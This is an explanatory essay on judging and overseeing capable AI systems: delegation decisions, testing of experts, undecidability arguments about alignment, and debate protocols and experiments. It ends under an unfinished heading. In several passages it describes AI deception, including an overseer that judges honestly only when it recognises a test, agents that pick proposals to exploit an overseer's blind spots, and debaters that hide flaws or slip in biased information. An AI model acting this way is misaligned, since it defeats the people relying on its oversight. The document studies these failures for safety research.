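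A delegate with different values can still be worth having when the range of decisions is narrow. Suppose a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. The principal cares only about the average, which is −$12.50, so she leaves it shut. The delegate learns one amount that the box doesn't contain. He dislikes risk and values the four amounts at −20, 5, 10 and 15. He opens the box if his values for the three remaining amounts add up to more than zero, which happens when he has ruled out the −$400 or the $25. This earns the principal about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues recommend delegating even with a $50 fee, but that fee would turn her gain into a loss.

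Information doesn't always make up for a difference in values. In another of their examples, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, and the delegate again learns one of the values it doesn't contain. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to the principal, with equal probability. The principal averages about 1.92 if she delegates and 2 if she always opens the box herself.

To make these calculations, the principal must know roughly which decisions will come up. That is hard to guarantee when the overseer is judging a capable agent, because the agent chooses what to propose. If training has taught the agent which proposals get approved, it will tend to make the ones the overseer judges least accurately. An overseer worth trusting on typical proposals may therefore not be worth trusting on the ones this agent selects.

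### What a track record can show

The natural way to earn trust is through results. An extended version of the same paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), treats delegation as trial and error, where the principal sometimes decides, sometimes delegates, and gradually moves towards whichever works better. In early simulations, the principal settled on the right choice. However, the paper warns that this method is less useful as the stakes rise. For example, a board can't use trial and error to learn whom to trust with operations if the errors are fatal.

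Even when mistakes do little harm, a good record can be very weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day. A common test of her forecasts is *calibration*, which requires rain on about 70% of the days to which she gave 70%, and likewise for her other forecasts. If it rains every second day, someone who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, though anyone who knew the pattern could predict each day with certainty. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a person who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test, whatever the weather turns out to be, by randomizing her forecasts in a suitable way.

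Sandroni showed in 2003 that other tests have the same problem as calibration. His result covers any test that runs for a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities were. The test can be treated as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and nature tries to make her fail. If nature had to reveal its random process first, she could announce that process and pass at least 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, she can do as well when she moves first, as long as she randomises. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass at least 95% of the time against every possible sequence of weather. The tester can be almost certain of a pass before the first day, whether or not the forecaster knows the true probabilities, so she learns nothing from the result.

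Later work extended this result to every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts an expert made along the way, which is all an ordinary track record contains. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) avoids the problem by requiring the expert to give a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. Any random method of choosing theories then fails the test on all but a "small" set of histories.

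"Small" here is a topological term, and a set that is small in this sense can still be very probable. Whatever finite list of hypotheses about the weather the tester has, a charlatan can make failing the test unlikely under all of them. A physician also couldn't supply a forecast for every possible history. But a developer can run a frozen copy of an AI overseer on many histories that never happened, so this kind of test may suit AI systems better than people.

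The impossibility results also depend on the strong requirement that the test pass an informed expert *whatever* the truth is. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, build a test that ignorant forecasters can't manipulate, by accepting that it will fail an informed one in a small set of cases. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) also prevents manipulation, by assuming that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, assume the kind of process that statisticians normally use, and require the expert to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. Some assumption of this kind is reasonable for a hospital, which knows enough about how patients respond to treatment, but is harder to defend for the actions of an unprecedented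 system.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define an expert as someone who can find out more, rather than someone who already knows the probabilities, and they use a bet to test for this ability. Suppose a new drug works on either three quarters or one quarter of patients. The board pays a self-proclaimed expert 45 to name the less likely outcome for the next patient, recovery or not, and she pays back 100 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who thinks the two rates are equally likely expects 45 − 50 = −5 and declines. An expert with the same opinion can spend 5 on a pilot study that identifies the right rate three times in four. This lowers her chance of paying the 100 from 1/2 to 3/8, so she expects 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and accepts.

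If the expert couldn't learn anything further, no contract would separate experts from charlatans, because an expert and a charlatan with the same opinion would face the same bet. Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that no contract that suits every expert can deter every charlatan, whatever he believes. A charlatan who was confident enough that the drug works would sign this one. The scheme also needs an expert who wants the money, and it is unclear what would take the place of money for an AI overseer.

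### Comparing two forecasters

Bluffing is much harder when a rival forecasts the same cases. Suppose one physician gives every patient an 80% chance of recovery, another gives 50%, and eight of the next ten patients recover. The probability of that sequence of results was 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, under the first physician's forecasts and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, under the second's. The results therefore favour the first physician by about 7 to 1. If the recovery rate stayed the same over a total of 40 patients, they would favour her by about 2,200 to 1.

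Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a comparison of this kind can tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one unless the two make nearly the same forecasts, in which case it hardly matters which one the board follows.

The minimax argument fails here because the informed rival's forecasts give the test some information about the truth. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the recovery rate is 80% or 20%. If a tester examines a charlatan alone, "a coin toss between 80% and 20%" could be the true theory, so the test must usually pass it. But if the coin lands on 80%, a rival who knows this starts by forecasting 80% while the charlatan starts at 50%, and he falls behind until he learns the rate from the patients' results.

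Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. On the days when one forecaster gives 70% and another 40%, the frequency of rain can't match both. A true expert is guaranteed to pass this test whatever the others do, and false experts fail except in a topologically small set of cases. Several false experts can't all manipulate a similar test at once, even if no true expert is present, but that test rejects some true experts.

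The guarantees that identify a true expert hold only if one is present, and all of these tests require forecasts that differ and outcomes that the tester can observe. Two copies of one AI model would make nearly the same forecasts, so comparing them would reveal little about either. Good information is also not enough if both experts want to mislead the board in the same way. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) find that a decision maker with two perfectly informed advisers never benefits from consulting both when their biases point in the same direction. Two AI overseers might share such a bias if training rewarded both for letting work proceed.

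The board would also struggle to judge the overseer by observing outcomes. If the overseer vetoes an operation, the board never learns whether it would have gone wrong. And if disasters are rare, even a long record barely helps to distinguish a good estimate from a bad one. Suppose one overseer puts the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000 per act and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. A thousand acts without a disaster favour the second estimate by only about 2.7 to 1. If the board initially thought the first overseer was three times as likely to be right, it would still slightly favour the first.

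### Goldman's novice and an AI that may recognise tests

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified assessors think of them, their interests and biases, and their past records.

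A novice who can't follow an argument can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman thought this could be some evidence of expertise. It is weaker evidence about an AI overseer, because training on human approval rewards answers that look convincing, so a model can become quicker and more fluent without becoming more accurate. Researchers study debate to find out whether having two AI systems argue against each other would solve this problem.

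On Goldman's account, agreement among experts counts as further evidence only to the extent that the additional experts have some independent basis for their opinions. If a thousand followers believe whatever their guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence of the guru's own opinion. AI overseers built from the same model and data come close to this case.

A physician's degrees and licences show how assessors have judged her. The equivalent for an AI overseer would be the results of outside evaluations. But the evaluators also rely largely on the overseer's behaviour on tests, and the board has to decide whether to trust them. It helps if they have more skill than the board or more access, for instance to the model's activations.

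Evidence about interests may be the only kind that is easier to get about an AI than about a human expert. Developers decide what an overseer's training rewards, whereas nobody can redesign a physician's motives. They can avoid rewarding approvals that help a product ship on time, and let outsiders inspect the training records. This removes one known source of bias, but it doesn't reveal what goals the training produced.

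Goldman gave particular weight to experts' past records, because a claim that a novice can't judge today may become easy to check later. For example, a novice who can't calculate the date of the next eclipse can still see whether it happens when an astronomer predicted. The board can test an AI overseer in this way on old cases whose outcomes the board knows, if those cases weren't in the overseer's training data.

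This evidence is unreliable if the overseer can recognise tests. Suppose it judges honestly whenever it recognises a test and approves bad operations otherwise. If it recognises every test, its record will match an honest overseer's, so a thousand perfect results shouldn't change the board's opinion. If it mistakes one test in a hundred for real work, it has a 37% chance of a clean record after 100 tests, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 after 1,000. Making some tests indistinguishable from real work therefore matters more than running a great many of them. Even then, the overseer might be dishonest only in rare cases that no test resembles.

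### What undecidability proves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that a general AI system will stay safe, and that if other AI systems supervise it, the same problem applies to them. If this is right, the board's problem has no complete solution, however good its tests are.

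The argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. No algorithm can decide correctly for *every* program whether its behavior has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. For any program H, one can write a second program that runs H and does something forbidden if H ever finishes. The second program is safe exactly when H never finishes. An infallible safety checker could therefore determine for every program whether it finishes, which Alan Turing had proved no program can do.

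Gumbau Mezquita also applies the theorem to systems that modify themselves. Under certain conditions on how systems change, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next change will preserve its safety status. He then considers a tower of supervisors, each overseeing the system below it. A supervisor much weaker than the agent will miss some violations, while one strong enough to follow everything the agent does is itself a general system, so the theorem applies to it and to any supervisor placed above it. The top supervisor therefore remains uncertified, however many are added.

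The theorems about all programs are sound, but they don't show that a particular supervisor can't be proved safe. A question is undecidable when no single method answers it correctly for every program in an infinite collection. It can still be settled for some of those programs. Many are easy to prove safe, such as one that always prints "no", and engineers have proved that seL4, the core of a real operating system, meets its specification. Developers don't need to judge every possible program, because they can choose to build one they are able to analyse.

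Gumbau Mezquita partly agrees. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but adds that the search may be hopelessly long, as it would be for chess with its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. He also objects that a safety certificate for the current system doesn't cover what the system later becomes. A developer can respond by refusing every change that comes without a proof of safety. This policy blocks some harmless changes, but it is still possible under Rice's theorem, which rules out only a checker that is always right *and* always reaches a verdict, not one that may answer "don't know". Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such measures as sacrifices of generality or speed, but a hospital might be willing to make them.

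Another weakness of the tower is that the theorem about it assumes every supervisor modifies itself, but the argument for needing strong supervisors shows at most that they must be able to run any computation. People could prevent a supervisor from modifying itself. A supervisor also may not need to be as capable as the agent, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. If the agent has to supply a proof that its act is safe, a short, unchanging program can check the proof.

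Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any checker that approves systems based only on how they do on a finite set of inputs can be fooled at every stage. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This construction relies on the inputs being fixed in advance. If testers draw them secretly at random, this system would almost certainly fail, though one that misbehaves on very few inputs would probably still pass.

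He is right that a tower of supervisors must end in something that people accept without further proof. But the board is much better off accepting a short program that many independent people have read than a system as capable as the agent. Stating what the agent must prove is harder. Nobody knows how to define "this operation will not harm the patient" precisely enough for a proof checker, and a proof about the robot's commands would protect her only if it also included an accurate model of her body.

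## Debate: how a weaker judge might decide between stronger systems

Some questions are too imprecise for a proof checker and too large for people to judge as a whole, but people can often judge parts of them. Debate is a protocol that uses those partial judgements to help decide the whole question. Two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge less capable than they are, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the protocol as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't evaluate directly.

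In the simplest version, two systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Alice and Bob can be two copies of the same model, so that neither is more capable than the other. After training, users can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

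In an example from Irving and colleagues' paper, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped listening after Alice's reply, she would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. A debate follows only one line through all the possible arguments, so she never hears about the beaches or the weather in February. Irving and colleagues hope that strong debaters will pick the line that decides the matter.

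The proposal depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The rules favour refutation, since a debater can win by exposing one flaw without answering every point. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

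### Finding one wrong entry in a million

An arithmetic example shows how a judge can settle a dispute about something far too big for her to check. Suppose a hospital group has a ledger of 1,048,576 (2^20) payments that total $50,000,000. Alice says the total is $50,000,900 and Bob disputes this, but the judge has time to look up only one payment.

Alice must give a total for each half of the ledger, and the two figures must add up to the total she is defending. Since that total is false, at least one of her figures must be false. Say the true totals are $24 million and $26 million. If she gives the first one correctly, she has to claim $26,000,900 for the second, and Bob points to the second. If she spreads the extra $900 over both halves, both figures are false and Bob can point to either. Alice then splits the half Bob chose in two and gives a total for each part, Bob again points to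 a false one, and so on.

The number of payments in dispute falls from 1,048,576 to 524,288, then to 262,144, and after 20 rounds to one. Alice has committed to a figure for that payment, say $1,000. The judge looks it up, finds $100, and declares Bob the winner. Her only other work was 20 additions to check that each pair of figures was consistent. If the judge had looked up 20 payments at random instead, her chance of finding the single wrong one would have been about 1 in 52,000.

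If Alice's total is right, she can give the right figures in every round, so Bob ends up disputing a correct entry and loses. The honest debater can therefore win in either case. But if her total is wrong, Bob has to know which half is false. Here he can find out by adding up the payments himself, but much of the later work on debate concerns questions where a debater has no such method.

### What perfect debaters could settle

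Irving and colleagues use halving to count prime numbers. Counting the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ this way would take 333 rounds, and the judge would test only one number. To describe what debate could achieve in general, they compare debate with the classes computer scientists use to sort problems.

A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. A method whose steps double with each extra symbol takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for long questions. For a question of 100 symbols, it would take about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10,000 for a method whose steps grow as the square of the length. In the comparison, a polynomial-time program stands in for the human judge, and the question is which problems it could settle with different kinds of help.

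| Help the judge gets | What the judge does | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | Works out the answer | P |
| One AI system offers an answer with evidence | Checks the evidence | NP |
| Alice makes a claim and Bob makes one reply | Weighs the claim against the reply | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob take a polynomial number of turns | Judges the finished debate | PSPACE |

Each class contains the one above it, and most computer scientists believe that each is larger, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE consists of the problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is perfect play in the board game Go with a limit on the number of turns. Debate has the same structure. Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. A computer can search every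 possibility while storing only the current line of debate, so it needs little memory but may need an enormous amount of time.

A single AI system can also convince a polynomial-time judge of anything in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that researchers still turned to debate because Shamir's method requires an exact mathematical description of the task. His method fails if the task includes questions to a person whose judgement nobody can write as a formula, while the result for debate still holds.

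The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs, and Irving and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds in real debates. A human judge may reject a true statement because it conflicts with what she already believes, or she may have to rule on a dispute about terms she doesn't know. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies its opponent can't refute. An honest debater also can't search an exponentially large set of arguments.

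### Debate with limited computing time

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They call these debates doubly efficient because the judge also does far less work than the honest side. Their main tool is *cross-examination*, in which the participants can question copies of a debater, and the copies can't communicate with each other.

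When every step of a task has one right answer, the method is simple. Alice writes out all the steps, Bob names one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The harder case is where people would disagree about a step. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Everyone has agreed on a plan, which includes excluding any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice claims that the plan would lead to the answer "yes" with a probability of at least two thirds, and Bob denies it. Each step goes as follows:

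1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes" at this step, given the earlier steps it depends on. For instance, she says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. The debaters produce a random number together. Alice gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If either number is random, so is the result.
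3. If the result is 0.75 or less, Alice records a "yes" for this step, and otherwise a "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice broke the rules, for instance by giving a wrong probability. The judge then puts this one question to human raters many times. If the share of "yes" answers is close enough to 75%, Alice wins, and if not, Bob wins.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the last entry in the record as the verdict.

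The random number deals with a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. If Alice could choose the outcome of each uncertain step, she might choose outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to a very unlikely conclusion.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities could still add up. Suppose a product is safe only if it passes 1,000 separate judgements, and it has a 99.9% chance of passing each. Its chance of passing them all is about 37%. If Alice reports 100% each time, each report is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but together they make an unlikely conclusion look certain. The judge would need an enormous sample of human answers on a single step to catch her.

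The proof therefore requires the computation to be stable. This means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most *ε*, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* × *ε*. The judge has to detect errors proportional in size to 1/*K*, which takes a number of human answers proportional to *K*². If *K* stays the same as the task grows, the judge's work also stays the same. In the product example, *K* can be several hundred, and the method would then save nothing over asking about every step.

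A fixed amount of work can still be large. For *K* = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million human answers to one question, because the judge must detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose such numbers to make the proof work, not to estimate how many answers a debate would need in practice. The proof also guarantees the right side only a 60% chance of winning a single debate, though a majority vote over 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time.

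People take part only during training. Afterwards, users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects. A more lasting limitation is that Alice must write out her whole argument in a form that people could check given enough time. For a large computer program, she would have to explain why every piece of code works.

### Obfuscated arguments

Halving spares Alice from writing everything out, but it also lets her hide a flaw that nobody can find. For example, somebody might multiply two secret 300-digit primes to make a 600-digit number. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, but Alice still claims that it is prime.

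Alice divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find out which. Bob has to guess a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and he guesses again until one candidate is left. The judge divides the number by that candidate and almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, so Alice wins with a claim that both debaters know is false.

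This is an *obfuscated argument*, one known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. In this case Bob could avoid the problem if the rules let him show the judge the fast test, but other questions may have no such test. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

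*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable the subclaims are and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until human judgement settles the last one. At each stage, Alice gains or loses points depending on whether she was right about Bob's error and how large it was.

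In the prime number example, Bob can assign each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true and still assign zero probability to all ten being true, because he states probabilities for the whole set together. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She could gain on average only if she knew where the factor was, but then it would be harder to hide it from Bob, who can use her as a source of information while he prepares.

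Bob's probabilities can differ from the truth as long as Alice can't detect the difference, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can find such probabilities with somewhat more computation than Alice uses. How much more depends heavily on the number of subclaims, *q*, because the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*). That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time.

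An honest Alice can rely on winning only under two further assumptions, that she can answer every subclaim in her own argument and that the argument is stable. Stable means that if each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, at least a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. This gives *ρ* = 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance of error in the conclusion.

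Without stability, Alice may lose even though she is right. That failure is reasonable when refusing a claim does little harm, and a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob has to adapt to the particular Alice he faces. The reward for honesty can also be tiny. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels of subclaims below the original question, the proof guarantees an honest Alice an average of only 1/4,096 of the largest reward in the final round, which could be hard to detect in training.

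The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### How much the judge must ask

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate the judge could read and still decide correctly. They measure the amount read in bits, each a single yes-or-no symbol. Suppose Alice claims to have run a computation with 1,048,576 logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. She writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he thinks is wrong. Naming one gate out of that many takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

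The number of bits the judge must read rises by only one each time the computation doubles in size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem an efficient debate can settle, she needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, she must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Each bit she reads at most doubles the number of places where she might look next, so if she read fewer, some part of the question could never affect her verdict.

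These debaters are all-powerful, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. Reading a bit is also much easier than deciding whether a medical study has a serious flaw. The result therefore shows that a judge needn't read much. It doesn't show that her decisions would be easy or that real debaters could find the flaws for her.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to debaters with limited computing power and presents a simpler protocol for stable arguments. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without having to read any of them, and has a slightly better than 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't support her. Alice must then break down her claim about that paper in the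 same way, until a person can judge what remains.

If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support her, one false subclaim could have overturned the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it would have been only 1 in 50. The protocol lets him show that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once. Li and colleagues calculate this sensitivity for any rule that combines subclaims, and it is the same number *ρ* as in prover-estimator debate. Bob can use the calculation to weight his random choice so that he picks a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*.

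Over *d* levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 293 repeated debates would catch it with 99% probability. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss justifies rejecting her claim. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for each question separately.

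Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better when human judgement is a *black box*, which the participants can question but can't read like computer code. If the sensitivity is exactly 4 at each of three levels and the final questions are all different, a protocol must consult human judgement at least 52 times to be right 90% of the time. This total includes answers that Bob predicts for himself. It is consistent with the 23 bits above, which leave out the work of an all-powerful Bob who finds the error without help.

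The drawback is that Alice can't use an argument in which every step has to be right. The sensitivity of 99 such steps is 99, so with three levels of them the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate falls to about one in a million. Li and colleagues think one should distrust a conclusion that depends so delicately on fuzzy human judgements. That seems right for a survey of research, but it is much more restrictive for a computer program or an operation, where one wrong step can make the whole thing fail. An honest debater would then have to find a sturdier argument, perhaps from several independent checks of each step, or lose despite being right.

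### Choosing which truths to tell

Even if a debate always ends in the right verdict, the debaters have some freedom to choose which true facts to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. Many true facts might show that it is, and a debater could pick the ones that also suggest neglected maintenance, even though nobody asked about the cause.

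They measure such a leak in bits. A question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of uncertainty, and the leak is how much seeing the debate reduces that uncertainty, beyond what the judge could already tell from the question. In a version of their search example, a bridge has 40 defective bolts, 30 on one side and 10 on the other. The 30 are on the north side if the cause is poor maintenance and on the south side if it is a design fault. Before the debate, both causes are equally likely.

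An AI system has to name one defective bolt to prove that a bridge is unsafe. If it searches at random, the bolt it names comes from the worse side three times in four, which leaks about 0.19 bits of information. If it names a northern bolt whenever maintenance is to blame and a southern one otherwise, it leaks the whole bit to anyone who knows this rule. In both cases, the bolt it names is defective and the verdict is correct.

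Holland and colleagues then apply the measure to doubly-efficient debate. Alice adds a small amount Δ to every probability she reports if the hidden answer is "yes", and subtracts it if the answer is "no". As long as Δ is below 1/(2,400 × *K*), Bob almost never has grounds to stop her, and her chance of winning hardly changes. The leak grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until the answer is fully revealed. For *K* = 1, this guarantees a large leak only in debates with millions of rounds. I think the bolts example is more worrying, because a debater who can choose among true statements may leak as much in one sentence.

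Their partial remedy also lets Bob stop the debate if Alice's errors over the last *W* rounds are consistently biased in one direction. Random errors mostly cancel out over many rounds, so the judge can detect a much smaller bias than she could in a single answer. In their analysis, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with a large enough steady bias wins less than 1% of the time. But *W* has to exceed 256 before this guarantee covers any bias small enough to be safe under the original rules, and a longer window means more work for the judge.

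A debater could also avoid the test by leaning one way in odd rounds and the other way in even ones. Holland and colleagues accept that they have limited only one strategy and that debates can still leak information. Their remedy doesn't restrict which bolt Alice names. The measure also doesn't distinguish harmful leaks from useful ones, and the judge might be glad to learn that poor maintenance caused the damage. They mention another possible measure, how close the judge's beliefs come to what the debater wants her to believe, which seems closer to the real danger.

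### One model without an opponent

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. A person who asks a chatbot for advice is in much the same position as this judge. If the consultant leaves out an important fact, there is no opponent to mention it. In experiments, judges have been less accurate with consultancy than with debate when half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer.

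Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, keep the single model but give its eloquence no weight. The user accepts the model's claim only after it passes enough checks, each with a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. She rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check, or if she runs out of rounds first.

One of their examples is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements about speakers and rooms, she can pick one at random and compare the schedule with the records. When there is a conflict, she has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. She would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so she would do better to check all 20 requirements once.

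Random checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error. For example, a standard test for the product of two large tables of numbers catches a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests. More checks also give the user more chances to make a mistake. If she wrongly fails a correct claim in 2% of checks, the claim has a 90% chance of passing five checks but only a 30% chance of passing 59.

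The guarantee holds however capable the model is, but it requires a reliable bound for every kind of check. Such a bound is possible for schedules and multiplication, but nobody has one for judging whether an operation is right for a particular patient. The paper's simulations used language models in place of human users, so they don't show how often people would make mistakes.

Chen and colleagues address tasks that depend on human judgement, where Shamir's method fails. No single-model proof can cover all such tasks, because if a result depends on every one of a million judgements, the judge has to check them all. Their method works if the result is robust. For example, if the result would stay the same even with 10% of the judgements changed, a model that reports a false result must have falsified more than 10% of them, and 44 random checks would find at least one falsified judgement with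 99% probability. The model also has to prove that it asked the right questions, since later questions can depend on earlier answers. It therefore sends the judge a kind of mathematical fingerprint of its record before it learns which parts she will check.

Li and colleagues point out that this robustness is a special case of the stability their own debates require. In those debates, Bob only works out how sensitive Alice's argument is and makes a weighted random choice, and a trusted program could perhaps do both. A second debater is most useful when he knows where the flaw is. In the ledger example, Bob could lead the judge to the one wrong payment in a million, which random checks would almost certainly miss.

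## Debate in experiments with human and AI judges

The proofs about debate assume judges who rarely err and debaters who find the decisive point. Debate is intended for questions that people can't settle, but to measure how well real judges do, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They therefore put the judge at a disadvantage and test whether the debaters' arguments make up for it.

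### How experimenters create a knowledge gap

One way to give debaters knowledge that the judge lacks is to hide a text from the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes experiments in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The judge must choose between two answers to a question about the story, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The debaters can quote the story, and the system certifies that the quotations are genuine. This design tests whether debate can get evidence to a judge who lacks it. But the judge could understand the story by reading it, whereas an AI system beyond human ability might use reasoning that no person could follow even with all the facts.

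Other experimenters show the judge everything but use a weaker AI model as the judge. This better approximates a gap in reasoning ability, and they can repeat it thousands of times. However, two models from one company share much of their training, so the weaker one may follow the stronger one's arguments more easily than a person could follow a superhuman system's, and it may have the same blind spots.

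A third design tests whether a debate can correct a mistaken belief, using factual claims that many people get wrong. People could look up most of these facts, so the design reveals little about long or difficult reasoning. Failure in any of these experiments would be a bad sign for harder cases, but success might not carry over to debaters who know things that no human knows.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose a judge believes whatever a consultant says. If the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the judge will be too. The second arrangement, called *open consultancy*, is a harder baseline for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often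 with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

### Early studies

In 2022, debates of one or two turns failed to improve people's answers to questions about stories they couldn't see. Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate between copies of GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, showed no advantage over consultancy.

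Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between AI models helped judges answer questions about a story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, which supports the idea that persuasion favours the truth when both sides can use it.

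*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and others, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these problems, and debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

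### When a critic helps a weaker model

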